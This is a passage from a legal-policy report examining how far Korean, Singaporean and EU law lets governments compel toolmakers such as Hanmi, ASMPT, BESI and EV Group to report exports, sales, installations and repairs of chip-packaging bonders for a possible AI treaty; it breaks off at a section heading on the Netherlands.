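Korea's most useful clause for carrying out treaties is Article 5 of the Foreign Trade Act. It lets MOTIR restrict or ban exports when necessary to perform duties under trade treaties and accepted international law to maintain international peace and security. Chambers reports that MOTIR uses Article 5 to control rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process and trade with several countries in conflict. The Kimberley Process is a political arrangement, not a treaty, which suggests that MOTIR reads Article 5 broadly.

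This clause suits toolmaker reporting because Article 48 expressly covers goods restricted under it. Once MOTIR restricted bonder exports to carry out an AI treaty, it could demand reports from the permit holders, even if bonders were still not strategic items. The procedure is also fairly simple. The Republic of Korea's *Enforcement Decree of the Foreign Trade Act* (2017) requires MOTIR to consult other ministries and publish the measure, but does not require the factual investigation that must come before a restriction on most other grounds.

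Article 11 offers a weaker route. It lets MOTIR require export approval to fulfil an obligation under any treaty, whether or not the treaty concerns peace and security. But Article 48 does not mention goods restricted in this way. The penalties are also lower. In the 2016 translation, exporting without approval carries up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, compared with five years or a fine of three times the goods' value under Article 5.

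Article 9 is the only part of the Act that might cover a domestic sale. It lets MOTIR ask companies for data it needs to honour a trade treaty that Korea has concluded, and the text does not limit these requests to exports. If an AI treaty required Korea to declare every bonder on its territory, and the treaty counted as one "concerning trade", MOTIR could ask Hanmi for its domestic sales. It is easier to argue that a treaty concerns trade if it regulates transfers of equipment than if it only caps computing power. The Act sets no fine for refusing a request, and it restricts what officials may do with the data.

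### Powers to investigate leaks

The industrial technology protection act is a poor basis for a register of machines because the files it produces describe transfers of know-how. A company needs MOTIR's approval to export core technology that it developed with government research money, and must notify MOTIR in advance if it used only its own money.

Article 17 lets the minister survey how companies protect and manage industrial technology, and the companies must supply data unless special circumstances excuse them. MOTIR could ask Hanmi who can open its design files or whether departing engineers sign confidentiality agreements, but those questions have little to do with where each bonder in Korea is located.

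The minister's investigative powers are stronger once somebody suspects a leak. Under Article 15, the minister and the intelligence agency must investigate when they learn of a prohibited act, such as stealing industrial technology. If they suspected a Hanmi engineer of carrying SK Hynix's stacking methods to a plant abroad, they would have good reason to want records of that engineer's visits, but not of every other engineer's.

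### Could the minister demand a list of Hanmi's bonders at SK Hynix?

Hanmi has sold thermocompression bonders to SK Hynix for years. Article 45 of the strategic industries act might let the minister order Hanmi to list every bonder it has installed at SK Hynix's Korean plants, with serial numbers, buildings and installation dates. The minister couldn't use the Foreign Trade Act for this, because Hanmi didn't export those bonders.

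SK Hynix almost certainly belongs to a strategic industry, since the Act's definition includes making products based on strategic technologies. Hanmi does too if its own designs qualify as strategic technologies. If they don't, Hanmi may still be one of the "relevant" corporations that Article 45 covers. The law firm Lee & Ko, in a summary published by Chambers, takes the term to mean organisations "associated with strategic industries". Hanmi would find it hard to argue that it falls outside that description, because its machines stack SK Hynix's memory.

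The list would also count as data on Hanmi's business affairs, which plainly include what it sold, to whom and where it installed the goods.

The doubt is whether the order is "necessary for supervision". Article 45 does not say what the minister supervises, so that has to be worked out from the rest of the Act. No article regulates who may own a bonder or requires anyone to register one, but the minister oversees several other duties, and three of them could support at least part of the demand.

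The most useful of these is the protection of strategic technology. Article 14 requires companies that hold it to set up protected zones, control access to them and sign confidentiality agreements with staff who handle the technology. An official checking SK Hynix's protected zones might reasonably ask which outside companies have machines there and whose engineers come in to repair them. Hanmi's answer would cover the bonders on those lines and some of its service visits, but it would not need to include the parts an engineer fitted or bonders on lines that use no strategic technology.

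Subsidies are another possible reason. The Act lets the state subsidise facilities in special industrial complexes, and the minister can cancel a complex's status if somebody misuses a subsidy. Checking that a subsidised bonder exists and is in the right building is ordinary supervision. But the Act normally reserves these subsidies for small and medium-sized companies and research institutes, so this reason would cover few of SK Hynix's machines.

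The minister might also rely on Article 10, which lets the government adjust production and deliveries for up to six months if a disaster or a sudden change in trade conditions threatens the supply of items related to strategic technology. The government can request data from the companies that handle the items and from their customers. Bonders could qualify if, for example, a foreign supplier stopped shipping a critical part. The government must first take the matter through a committee chaired by the prime minister and then the State Council (the cabinet). The Act sets no fine for a company that refuses a data request.

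A one-time order to report only the bonders on sensitive lines, issued to check access controls, would therefore probably be lawful. An order to report all of Hanmi's bonders at SK Hynix so that Korea could complete a treaty declaration would probably be unlawful, because it would turn the minister's power to supervise the Act's existing duties into a power to create a new duty. Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations would strengthen Hanmi's case against such an order.

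MOTIR could reasonably reply by citing the purpose clause of the strategic industries act, which includes national and economic security. Knowing where the country's HBM capacity stands is useful for both. Article 45 contains no list of permitted subjects, so a court might let the minister decide what supervision requires. Lee & Ko noted in the Act's early days that very few precedents addressed it. But courts normally use a purpose clause to interpret the powers an act grants, not to add missing ones.

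Repeated orders would be harder to defend than a single one. Article 45 has no provision for regular reports, and an access check does not require Hanmi to report its new deliveries every month.

### What happens if Hanmi refuses

Hanmi would face a fine of up to 10 million won, far less than the price of one bonder. The minister could then send officials to its offices to inspect documents and ask questions, but the maximum fine for obstructing them is also 10 million won. Article 45 lets officials enter and take "necessary measures, such as" inspecting documents. This may allow them to read the serial number on a bonder, though the article does not specifically mention examining machines.

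In practice, Hanmi would probably answer MOTIR. The ministry designates strategic technologies and helps decide who receives state support, so a toolmaker has good reason to stay on good terms with it. Hanmi might hesitate because SK Hynix may regard the number of bonders on a line as a secret. A binding order would protect Hanmi only if it was valid, so Hanmi would want to check that before answering.

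The minister could avoid much of this by sending the order to SK Hynix, which fits Article 45 more clearly, knows where its machines are now, and can list those from every supplier. Hanwha Semitech began selling thermocompression bonders to SK Hynix in 2025, so Hanmi's list alone would be incomplete. The "supervision" problem would remain, and a treaty body would still want the toolmakers' lists to check against SK Hynix's.

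### Other laws on chips and supply

MOTIR also has less forceful ways to collect information about domestic sales. Article 7 of the strategic industries act requires the government to survey strategic industries every year, and Article 8 lets it compile statistics on them. The Statistics Act governs those statistics, so the data companies submit for them is unsuitable for checking on individual companies.

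In January 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act for the semiconductor industry, which mainly supports the industry through subsidies, industrial clusters, and supplies of power and water. The framework act on supply chains, in force since June 2024, is meant to prevent and manage shortages. MOTIR might use either law to ask how many bonders Korean plants need or who supplies their parts. But like METI, it would have difficulty explaining why it needed every machine's serial number to plan for shortages.

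### Repairs and sales outside Korea

Korean trade law can treat a repair abroad as an export. The enforcement decree defines exporting to include services that a Korean resident provides to a non-resident in ways the minister specifies. Its list of services includes engineering, and the minister can add others by notice. The definition also covers some sales in which goods move from one foreign country to another, so Hanmi could be exporting a bonder even if the machine never enters Korea.

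These rules don't produce service records today, because Article 48 depends on a permit and ordinary repairs don't need one. Chambers notes an exemption for the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that need no permit or already have one. The broad definition would matter under a treaty. Article 5 applies to exports of services as well as goods, so MOTIR could restrict specified repairs and then demand reports from the companies it permitted to do them.

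Article 45 of the strategic industries act might cover a few foreign visits and shipments before then, since a company's business affairs include its business abroad. If Hanmi held strategic technology and MOTIR feared that a customer was copying it, the ministry could ask Hanmi which machines that customer had and who serviced them. As with domestic business, the demand could cover only the technology that MOTIR was trying to protect.

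### Verdict on the four records

| Record | Can MOTIR compel it today? | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Generally no, because bonders are probably unlisted; yes where a particular export needs a permit | Customs records identify buyers, but not each machine or its final site |
| Home sale | In part: a one-off order tied to supervising a strategic industry is arguable | No statute clearly supports a full register or monthly reports |
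| Installed-tool list | In part: bonders on Korean lines that use strategic technology | Other Korean lines and most foreign plants fall outside the supervisory purpose |
| Service visit | In part: visits to protected zones in Korea, as a check on access | Visits abroad rarely qualify, and MOTIR has no clear power to make toolmakers keep a log |

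## What can Singapore order ASMPT to report?

Singapore can require ASMPT to report every bonder it exports from Singapore, including models not on the control list. The power comes from an ordinary trade statute that requires a permit for almost every export. Singapore's dedicated export-control law is less useful because its power to demand information probably doesn't cover unlisted machines. Neither law gives Singapore much power to require reports on bonders that ASMPT builds in Singapore and sells to plants there. Such sales could be important because Micron started building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025.

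Singapore Customs administers both laws. The main duties fall on the exporter, which would normally be a Singapore subsidiary of ASMPT, not its Cayman Islands parent.

### Are bonders on the control list?

Singapore's main export-control law, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), forbids anyone to export "strategic goods" without a permit. These are the military and dual-use goods that the minister lists by order under section 4A. Section 5(2) is a catch-all that extends the control to unlisted goods if Customs has told the exporter that they are likely to help make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, or if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect this. As in Korea, making memory for AI processors is not a use that triggers the catch-all.

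Bonders are probably not on Singapore's current list of strategic goods, which took effect on December 1, 2025. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) compares it with the 2024 list and shows only one substantive change to the entry for chip-making equipment. The item on reactors that grow layers of compound semiconductors now includes reactors for certain materials containing oxygen. The other edits tidy up definitions. The entry covers steps such as growing crystal layers and printing circuits, but has no item for bonding, thinning or cutting chips.

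ASMPT would still have to check each model. One item covers automated systems that pass wafers between several different process tools. Some hybrid bonding lines combine cleaning, surface treatment and bonding, but they don't clearly fit this item because its examples of process tools are those for deposition, implantation and heat treatment. The minister could settle any doubt under section 35 by declaring in the official gazette that a machine is or is not a strategic good.

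As in Japan, a machine's specifications determine whether it is listed, according to Customs' *Guidebook on the Determination of Strategic Goods*. A new entry for HBM bonders would therefore have to describe them by a measurable property, such as how accurately they place a chip, and would also cover bonders that other manufacturers use for other products.

### Does section 11 cover an unlisted bonder?

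Section 11 lets a senior officer, without suspecting an offence, send a written notice demanding information or documents from anyone who can give information about "any act referred to in section 5, 6 or 9". Section 5 covers exports, section 6 covers brokering and section 9 covers breaches of permit conditions. Suppose ASMPT ships an unlisted bonder to a memory plant in Taiwan, and nobody suspects a weapons use. The officer could demand information about that shipment if it is an act referred to in section 5.

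Customs can reasonably argue that every export is an act to which section 5 refers. Section 5(2) names the export of "any goods" before adding the conditions about weapons, so those conditions could be read as determining only whether an export is forbidden. Section 5(8) uses similar wording about sending technology abroad, and seems to mean the sending itself, apart from any weapons use. Section 14, on search warrants, requires evidence of an "offence" under the same three sections that section 11 covers, so the drafters apparently chose the wider word "act" for section 11 on purpose.

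ASMPT has the better argument, though. Section 7 requires people to apply to Customs for a permit to carry out an act referred to in section 5(1) or (2). Nobody needs a strategic goods permit to export a harmless unlisted machine, which suggests that the acts referred to are only those that section 5 restricts. Customs' reading would also let officers use a weapons-control law to question exporters of ordinary goods such as food. Refusing to answer is a crime, so a court would want clearer wording before giving officers such a broad power.

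The bonder therefore probably falls outside section 11. Customs could still ask questions to find out whether section 5 applies, for example about the machine's specifications or a buyer with links to a missile programme. It could not use such questions to build a register of ordinary sales.

### What listing bonders would add

The minister could probably list bonders. Section 4A defines dual-use goods as goods "capable of being used" for both non-military and military purposes, and a machine that stacks memory for a commercial data centre can stack it for a military one. Read literally, the definition would also cover lorries and office chairs, so a court might look for a closer connection to military use. But the minister has already listed lithography machines and crystal-growing reactors, which are no more closely connected to military use than bonders are. The minister could add bonders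 by publishing an order in the gazette, without a vote in Parliament.

The Act exists to control goods that matter for armed forces and weapons of mass destruction. If the minister listed bonders only to help a treaty body monitor civilian AI developers, ASMPT could raise a harder objection, that the minister had used the power for a purpose the Act does not cover. This objection would be much weaker if the minister were genuinely concerned about military AI.

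Singapore's policy is probably a bigger obstacle than its law. Its current control list follows the 2024 EU dual-use list and, according to Feroz (2025) in *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a presentation to industry, aligns Singapore with the multilateral export-control regimes. An April 2025 advisory from Customs and the trade ministry, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies*, notes that several countries have imposed unilateral controls on chip-making equipment. It warns companies not to use their Singapore connection to evade those controls, but doesn't adopt them as Singapore law. Singapore would be more likely to list bonders after the EU or one of the multilateral regimes does.

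Listing would put ASMPT's exports clearly within section 11 and also bring them under section 10, which comes close to a standing reporting duty. Anyone who exports under a strategic goods permit must give Customs the details that regulations prescribe, keep the required records and prepare the required reports. The minister could use such regulations to require a serial number, a final site and confirmation of installation. A duty to report repairs would be harder to justify, because the records must relate to the export, and a repair six years later is only weakly related to it.

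Customs can also attach any conditions it thinks fit to a permit. But under section 9, breaking a condition is a crime only if regulations prescribe that condition. The minister would therefore do better to require installation reports through a condition in regulations than to leave it to individual permits.

Section 6 could cover sales of goods that never enter Singapore. For example, ASMPT's Singapore office might sell a bonder from a factory in Malaysia to a plant in Taiwan. Nothing would be exported from Singapore, but section 6 applies to anyone who negotiates a sale knowing it will probably move controlled goods between two foreign countries. That seems broad enough to include a company selling its own products, although "broker" usually means a middleman.

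The minister would have to name bonders in a second order, because the brokering rules now cover only certain arms, ammunition, bombs, missiles and explosives, and goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. ASMPT would then have to register with Customs and file the section 10 reports on these sales too. The rules would still not cover a machine made in China and sold to a plant there, because it never leaves the country.

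### Repairs need no permit

Advice on how to repair a bonder counts as technology under the Act, which defines the "use" of goods to include installing, maintaining and repairing them. If bonders and their technology were listed, ASMPT would ordinarily need a permit to email a repair manual to Taiwan. But section 5(5) exempts technology sent abroad as far as this is necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that the exporter shipped lawfully, whether or not those goods needed a permit.

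ASMPT can therefore support its machines for years without a permit, which means it does not have to file section 10 reports. The exemption weakens section 11 less because, if the technology were listed, Customs could still ask ASMPT what it had sent to a customer and why, to check that it had sent only what the repair required. A truthful answer would usually identify the machine, the site and the approximate date.

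Even so, Customs would learn only about repairs for which someone in Singapore sent or took something abroad. An engineer who flies to Taiwan with drawings on a laptop is exporting documents, because the Act treats electronic records as documents. But section 5 does not cover an engineer based in Taiwan who replaces a heating head from memory.

The exemption in section 5(5) does not cover spare parts, because it applies only to technology and documents. A heating head sent from Singapore is an export of goods, and Singapore's ordinary trade law covers it even if it is unlisted.

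### A permit for nearly every export

That ordinary trade law gives Customs the power that section 11 probably doesn't. Singapore Statutes Online's *Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations* (1995) require a permit from the Director-General of Customs to import or export goods, with a few exceptions such as personal effects, parcel post and air exports worth no more than S$1,000. The exceptions don't cover a bonder that leaves by air or sea freight. Traders make their customs declarations through these permits, which are separate from strategic goods permits.

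In Singapore, unlike in Korea, even an unlisted bonder is therefore exported under a permit. The Director-General decides the form of the permit application, so Customs could require exporters of bonders to enter a serial number and an installation address. Customs can also ask an applicant for more information in a particular case, and can attach conditions to the permit, such as requiring a report once the customer has installed the machine. Breaking a permit condition is an offence.

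Customs can also ask about machines that were exported long ago. Section 30 of the parent statute, the *Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995), lets the Director-General demand any document or information considered necessary for carrying out the Act. The demand can go to anyone who has imported or exported goods or been "concerned or interested" in them, so it could go to ASMPT even if a freight company had handled the shipment. The power is not limited to dual-use goods or suspected offences, and the section sets no time limit.

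A demand made to satisfy an AI treaty would have to serve the Act's stated aim, the "regulation, registration and control" of imports and exports. Because that aim includes registration, Customs has more room than METI has under Japan's rule of minimum necessary controls. Customs could easily justify asking ASMPT for a list of the bonders it exported last year. It could also justify asking where one of them is now if it is checking the original declaration or suspects that somebody has diverted the machine to a banned destination. It would find it harder to justify asking about every old machine.

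New regulations could reduce that difficulty. Section 3 lets the minister require importers, exporters and consignees (the people goods are sent to) to supply information "relating to" imported or exported goods. It also lets the minister create a register of any class of such goods. Customs could use section 30 to enforce those regulations. The minister need only present them to Parliament after publication, so a standing duty to report exported bonders wouldn't require a new Act. Read literally, "relating to" also covers information about a repair to an exported machine, but a court might find a repair several years after export too remote from the regulation of exports.

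The Act has no clause on carrying out treaties like those in Japanese and Korean law, and it doesn't appear to need one. Singapore already uses the Regulations to carry out UN sanctions. Since March 2022 the Regulations have also banned exports of certain goods to Russia, although no Security Council resolution required this. If the minister can use the Regulations to support a foreign policy Singapore chose for itself, using them to carry out a treaty Singapore had joined should be easier.

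### Plants in Singapore

Customs' powers also cover imported machines. If ASMPT builds a bonder in Malaysia and brings it to Singapore for a local plant, Customs has an import permit for it and can question both companies. The same is true of a Disco grinder or a BESI bonder that the plant imports. Regulations under section 3 could turn these records into a register of imported packaging tools, including those from makers that no other Singapore law covers. The register would give a treaty body much of the baseline that Japan and Korea can't easily provide for their own plants.

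The register would omit machines that ASMPT builds in Singapore and sells there. The Regulation of Imports and Exports Act doesn't apply to these machines because they are neither imported nor exported. Customs could point to a machine's imported parts, but that would hardly entitle it to trace the finished bonder to its buyer. Section 11 of the Strategic Goods (Control) Act doesn't help either, because section 5 doesn't control domestic sales, even of listed goods. Customs would have power again if the buyer later sold the bonder abroad.

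Singapore's investment-review law applies regardless of borders, but it covers investment and control rather than shipments, installed tools or service visits. Singapore Statutes Online's *Significant Investments Review Act 2024* (2024) is meant to protect national security by regulating investments in, and control of, critical entities. The minister can designate a company under the Act and then review who buys large stakes in it. The minister can also review ownership deals in an undesignated company that has acted against national security, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *Significant Investments Review Act 2024 Takes Effect on 28 March 2024* (2024).

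The government named the first designated companies on May 31, 2024, according to Rajah & Tann's *The Significant Investments Review Act* (2024). None of them was a chip toolmaker. Designating ASMPT would not let officials demand its machines' serial numbers and repair histories. The headings in Parliament of Singapore's *Significant Investments Review Bill* (2023) indicate that section 48 lets officials obtain information, but section 47 limits the purposes for which they may use their enforcement powers. To decide whether ASMPT was critical to Singapore, the trade ministry might reasonably ask which local plants depended on the company's machines, but that purpose would not cover the more detailed records. The supply laws in Japan and Korea have the same limit.

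### What refusal costs

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to file a section 10 report or answer a section 11 notice | S$10,000 (about US$8,000), six months in prison, or both |
| Breaking a prescribed condition of a strategic goods permit | S$50,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Giving false information in a strategic goods application, report or answer | S$50,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
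| Ignoring a demand under section 30 of the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act | S$6,000, six months in prison, or both |
| Breaking import or export regulations, if they set the highest penalty the Act allows for a first offence | S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods (whichever is greater), two years in prison, or both |

ASMPT could easily pay the fines for not reporting, and it may not face a trial. Singapore Customs can settle many offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act for up to S$10,000 each, according to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. But under both Acts, a director who agreed to the company's offence, or whose neglect or default led to it, is also guilty and can go to prison.

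Customs could also stop ASMPT from shipping bonders out of Singapore, which is an even more serious threat. Nearly every export needs a permit, and ignoring a section 30 demand breaks the import and export law. If an exporter breaks that law, the Regulations let Customs refuse it further permits for the goods concerned for as long as Customs thinks fit, whereas METI's export bans can last at most one year.

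Customs is less able to check whether an answer is true. It audits past shipments and inspects suspicious cargo at ports and in free trade zones. To search a factory under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, officers normally need a magistrate's warrant and reason to believe they will find evidence of an offence. The import and export law gives them routine access to traders' premises to check labels of origin, but not to compare the serial numbers on a plant's bonders with ASMPT's list.

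### Verdict on the four records

| Record | Can Singapore compel it today? | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Yes, for listed and unlisted machines, through permit applications or on request | Machines that ASMPT ships from factories in other countries |
| Home sale | Only if the machine was imported; no for one built in Singapore | No law examined here covers a purely domestic sale |
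| Installed-tool list | In part: a one-off list of machines that ASMPT imported or exported, as far as it knows where they are | The link to the original shipment weakens with age, and machines built and sold in Singapore are missing |
| Service visit | Generally no, though Customs can ask about spare parts sent abroad; a duty to report repairs of exported machines is arguable under new regulations | Repairs need no permit, and repairs of Singapore-built machines in local plants fall outside both trade laws |

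## What does EU law allow the Netherlands and Austria to demand?

EU law gives the Dutch and Austrian governments a good basis for asking BESI and EV Group about exports, but a much weaker basis for asking about machines that stay in the EU. In most cases, the power to demand an answer must come from national law.

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. It applies directly in every member state, and national authorities grant the permits and enforce the rules. The EU Chips Act of 2023 applies whether or not a machine leaves the Union, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can compel answers under it, and only during a declared supply crisis.

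### Are bonders on the EU list?

The Dual-Use Regulation requires a permit to export anything in its Annex I, the common control list. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the annex in November 2025. The new annex's entries for chip-making equipment cover machines that grow crystal layers, implant ions, print circuits, etch, or deposit films, but none covers bonding, thinning or dicing. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no packaging tools among that year's additions. The annex also lists some grinding machines as machine tools, but those entries concern metals, ceramics and composites, not silicon wafers.

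Two entries come close. One covers systems that pass wafers between process tools in a vacuum, but only if the tools grow crystal layers or implant ions, which excludes an ordinary hybrid bonding line. The other covers imprint lithography, in which a machine presses a circuit pattern into a coating. EV Group sells imprint machines as well as bonders, so it may already need permits for some exports.

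The list changed again on November 20, 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the export-control software company AEB, says the additions include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also mentions tools for making and inspecting lithography masks. Neither mentions bonders, but both cover only some of the changes. The cleaning entry may matter to EV Group and BESI because hybrid bonding needs extremely clean surfaces. A listed cleaning module could bring a whole bonding line under export control, but only if it was the line's principal element and the customer could feasibly remove it.

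The EU can add bonders to its dual-use control list without worldwide agreement. Since 2022 Russia has blocked updates to the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for coordinating dual-use controls, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In 2025 the Commission added blocked items to the EU list anyway, after all the member states had committed to controlling them.

Article 17, the EU's nearest equivalent to a treaty-performance clause, lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that member states accept in export-control regimes or by ratifying treaties. If the member states ratified an AI treaty that required controls on bonders, the Commission could add bonders to the list without proposing a new law, though Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, would have two months to object. Singapore's list follows the EU's, so Singapore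 might then add them too.

### Permits for unlisted machines

Under Article 4, the catch-all clause, an unlisted machine needs a permit if the authority tells the exporter that it may be used for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, or for military production in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can go further. Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions require a permit when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

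The rule on embargoed countries makes this catch-all broader than Singapore's. Governments disagree about whether the rule applies to China, because the EU's 1989 embargo on arms sales to China is only a political declaration. In any case, packaging civilian AI chips is not one of the listed uses.

Article 9 is more promising because it lets a member state require permits for unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security. In two German cases in 1995, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a threat to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect a state's own security. A government that saw secret AI chip production as such a threat could therefore probably add bonders to a national list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes a July 2026 compilation that includes a Dutch list of chip-making equipment and a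 broader Spanish list that also covers it.

Article 10 lets other member states use these lists. If the Netherlands listed hybrid bonders and EV Group planned to ship one to Taiwan, Austria could require a permit without listing bonders itself. It would do so by telling EV Group that the machine might be used in a way that threatened public security. EV Group would need a permit under Article 10 only after Austria notified it, so the article is better suited to stopping a suspicious order than to tracking routine sales.

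### What can officials learn after delivery?

A control list or catch-all only brings a machine into the permit system, and other provisions then produce the information about where it is.

| Source of information | What it can show after delivery | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permit conditions | Delivery, installation or resale, if the authority requires a report | Only machines that need a permit |
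| Exporters' records (Article 27) | Buyer and, where known, end user and end use | No duty to record serial numbers or later moves |
| Official inquiries (Article 28) | A machine's present site, if the toolmaker knows it | National law must supply the power |
| Technical assistance controls (Article 8) | Some repairs and training outside the EU | Normally only listed items with a suspected weapons or military use |

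Reporting conditions on export permits could provide the most complete information. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) notes that member states can issue "large project" authorisations, which cover exports of certain items to a particular end user or destination. If bonders needed export permits, the Netherlands could issue one authorisation for all BESI's deliveries to a new memory plant and require regular reports on what BESI had installed there.

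Article 28 could reach further because it doesn't depend on a permit. It requires each member state to enable its authorities to gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items. The Regulation defines these as items with both civil and military uses, and several articles refer to dual-use items not listed in Annex I. An unlisted bonder almost certainly qualifies, since it can stack memory for a military radar as well as a data centre.

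But Article 28 is an instruction to governments, so BESI has to answer officials' questions only if Dutch law gives them a matching power. The questions must also help officials apply the Regulation, and questions asked to collect data for a treaty declaration probably would not.

Article 27 directly requires exporters to keep records of their dual-use exports for at least five years and produce them on request. After that period, EU law would let EV Group discard its records on a bonder even if the machine was still in use, though national law can require more.

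The current Regulation introduced controls on technical assistance when it replaced an older one in 2021, according to Sidley's *New European Union Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force*. Technical assistance includes repair, maintenance and training, so the controls can cover service visits. But a company needs a permit only if the work concerns a listed item and the company knows, or the authority has told it, that the item may be for one of the uses in Article 4. Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items, but a routine repair at a commercial memory plant would still need no permit.

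### Why a sale from Austria to Germany is not an export

A bonder that EV Group ships from Austria to a plant in Dresden is not an export, because the Regulation uses the definition in EU customs law, under which goods must leave the Union's customs territory. Austria and Germany are both inside that territory, so EV Group files no customs declaration and normally needs no export permit. For export-control purposes, the sale resembles Hanmi's delivery within Korea from Incheon to Cheongju.

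Article 11 requires a permit for the most sensitive items, listed in Annex IV, even for a transfer within the EU, but bonders are not among them. Under the same article, Austria could require a permit for the transfer of a bonder to Germany if EV Group or the authority knew that the machine would go on to a country outside the EU without further processing, and if a direct export from Austria to that country would need a permit.

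Listing bonders in Annex I would help a little, because sellers must keep documents on transfers of listed items to other member states for at least three years and show them to their own country's authority on request. Austria could then ask EV Group for its documents on the Dresden bonder, but the rule would not cover a bonder sold to a plant in Austria.

Under the EU's Intrastat system, larger traders already send monthly returns on the goods they trade with other member states. The returns give the type and value of the goods and the other member state involved, but they don't identify each machine. Like other statistical returns, they are generally unsuitable for checking on individual companies.

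Austria could arguably create its own duty to report sales to Germany if the purpose were to collect treaty declarations. EV Group might object that Article 11 expressly lets member states require extra information about transfers of encryption products, which implies that they cannot require it for other goods. But Article 11 is about export control, and the Austrian law would have a different purpose.

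The EU's rules on free movement of goods are a more serious constraint. They prohibit unjustified barriers to trade between member states, although public security can justify some restrictions. Austria would find it easier to defend requiring the same short report for every sale, domestic or foreign, than requiring one only for sales to other member states. A duty to seek approval before each sale would be much harder to defend than a duty to report it afterwards.

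The European Commission is evaluating how well the Regulation works (*Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*). The evaluation could lead to changes in Article 11, but these would need new EU legislation.

### Information requests under the Chips Act

The EU passed the Chips Act in 2023, after the pandemic's chip shortages, to strengthen its chip industry and prepare for future shortages. In normal times, the Commission maps the semiconductor supply chain with the European Semiconductor Board, a body of member-state representatives, using mainly public and commercial data. The Commission can ask companies for more information, but they may decline. Member states also identify important companies and watch for disruptions. The Commission has acknowledged that this voluntary system doesn't give it enough timely information, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to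 strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*.

The Commission can demand answers only after the Council has declared a crisis, which requires a serious disruption of chip supply. Article 25 then lets the Commission ask companies in the supply chain, including toolmakers, about their production capacity and current disruptions. A company that ignores a request deliberately or through gross negligence faces a fine of up to €300,000.

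Even then, the request must help the Commission assess or relieve the shortage, so the Act has the same limit as the supply laws in Japan and Korea. The Commission could ask BESI how many hybrid bonders it can build next quarter, but it probably could not ask where each one already sold is now. The Act does not let the Dutch and Austrian governments issue these binding requests themselves.

The European Commission proposed the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) on June 3, 2026, to replace the 2023 Act. It was still in the legislative process in November, according to BILL, a legislative tracker. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, also titled *Chips Act 2.0*, describes closer coordination on mapping and monitoring the industry, with requests for information where relevant. Shortly before the proposal was published, Euronews (2026) reported that a draft included a more structured process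 for activating emergency measures.

The Commission's preferred option for revising the Act includes information requests outside a crisis, which would be the most important change for toolmakers. Governments could learn much more about packaging capacity in the EU if companies had to answer, but requests that companies could refuse without penalty would add little to today's voluntary ones. Either way, the revised Act would not support a treaty register unless Parliament and the Council extended its purpose beyond chip supplies.

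### Who could conclude an AI treaty?

The Netherlands and Austria probably could not agree to a treaty restricting bonder exports without the Union's involvement. Trade policy is an exclusive EU competence, so member states can legislate or make treaties on it only with the Union's authorisation. The Dual-Use Regulation is based on Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers trade policy. The Court held in *Werner* that an export restriction remains part of trade policy even when its aims concern foreign policy or security.

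The EU also has exclusive competence over treaties that could affect its existing common rules. A treaty that required permits for bonders would directly affect the Dual-Use Regulation.

The member states' main argument rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. They could add that an AI treaty's purpose would be to prevent dangerous AI, with trade controls only as a means. The EU Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in 2001 about the Cartagena Protocol, which regulates international movements of genetically modified organisms. It found that the protocol mainly concerned environmental protection, so the Union and its members shared competence.

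Existing practice also gives the states some support. According to a European Commission report, the EU itself belongs to only one export-control regime, the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. In the others, member states make the commitments and the EU then adds them to its common list.

The national-security argument is weakest for exports. The Court held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a state cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The argument is stronger for domestic sales, installed tools and repairs within the EU, where member states can generally act unless the Union has adopted common rules on the same subject. If Chips Act 2.0 required toolmakers to report in detail, the Union would have a better claim to negotiate on those records too.

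A treaty covering all four records would therefore probably need to be a mixed agreement, with both the Union and its member states as parties. Each member state would normally have to ratify it under its own constitution, so one national parliament could delay the treaty.

Other arrangements have precedents. The Arms Trade Treaty is open only to states, so in 2014 the Council authorised the member states to ratify it, including the parts within the Union's exclusive competence. In 2024 the Union signed the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, without its member states, because the EU's AI Act already regulated many of the same matters. But that convention largely exempts national security, which would be central to a treaty on secret chip production.

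The choice of parties could also decide whether the treaty covers the sale of the Dresden bonder. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover it either way, because it applies to transfers both within and between parties. If the final text covered only transfers between parties, it would cover the sale if Austria and Germany joined separately, but not if the Union joined as a single party for both.

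## What can the Netherlands order BESI to report?

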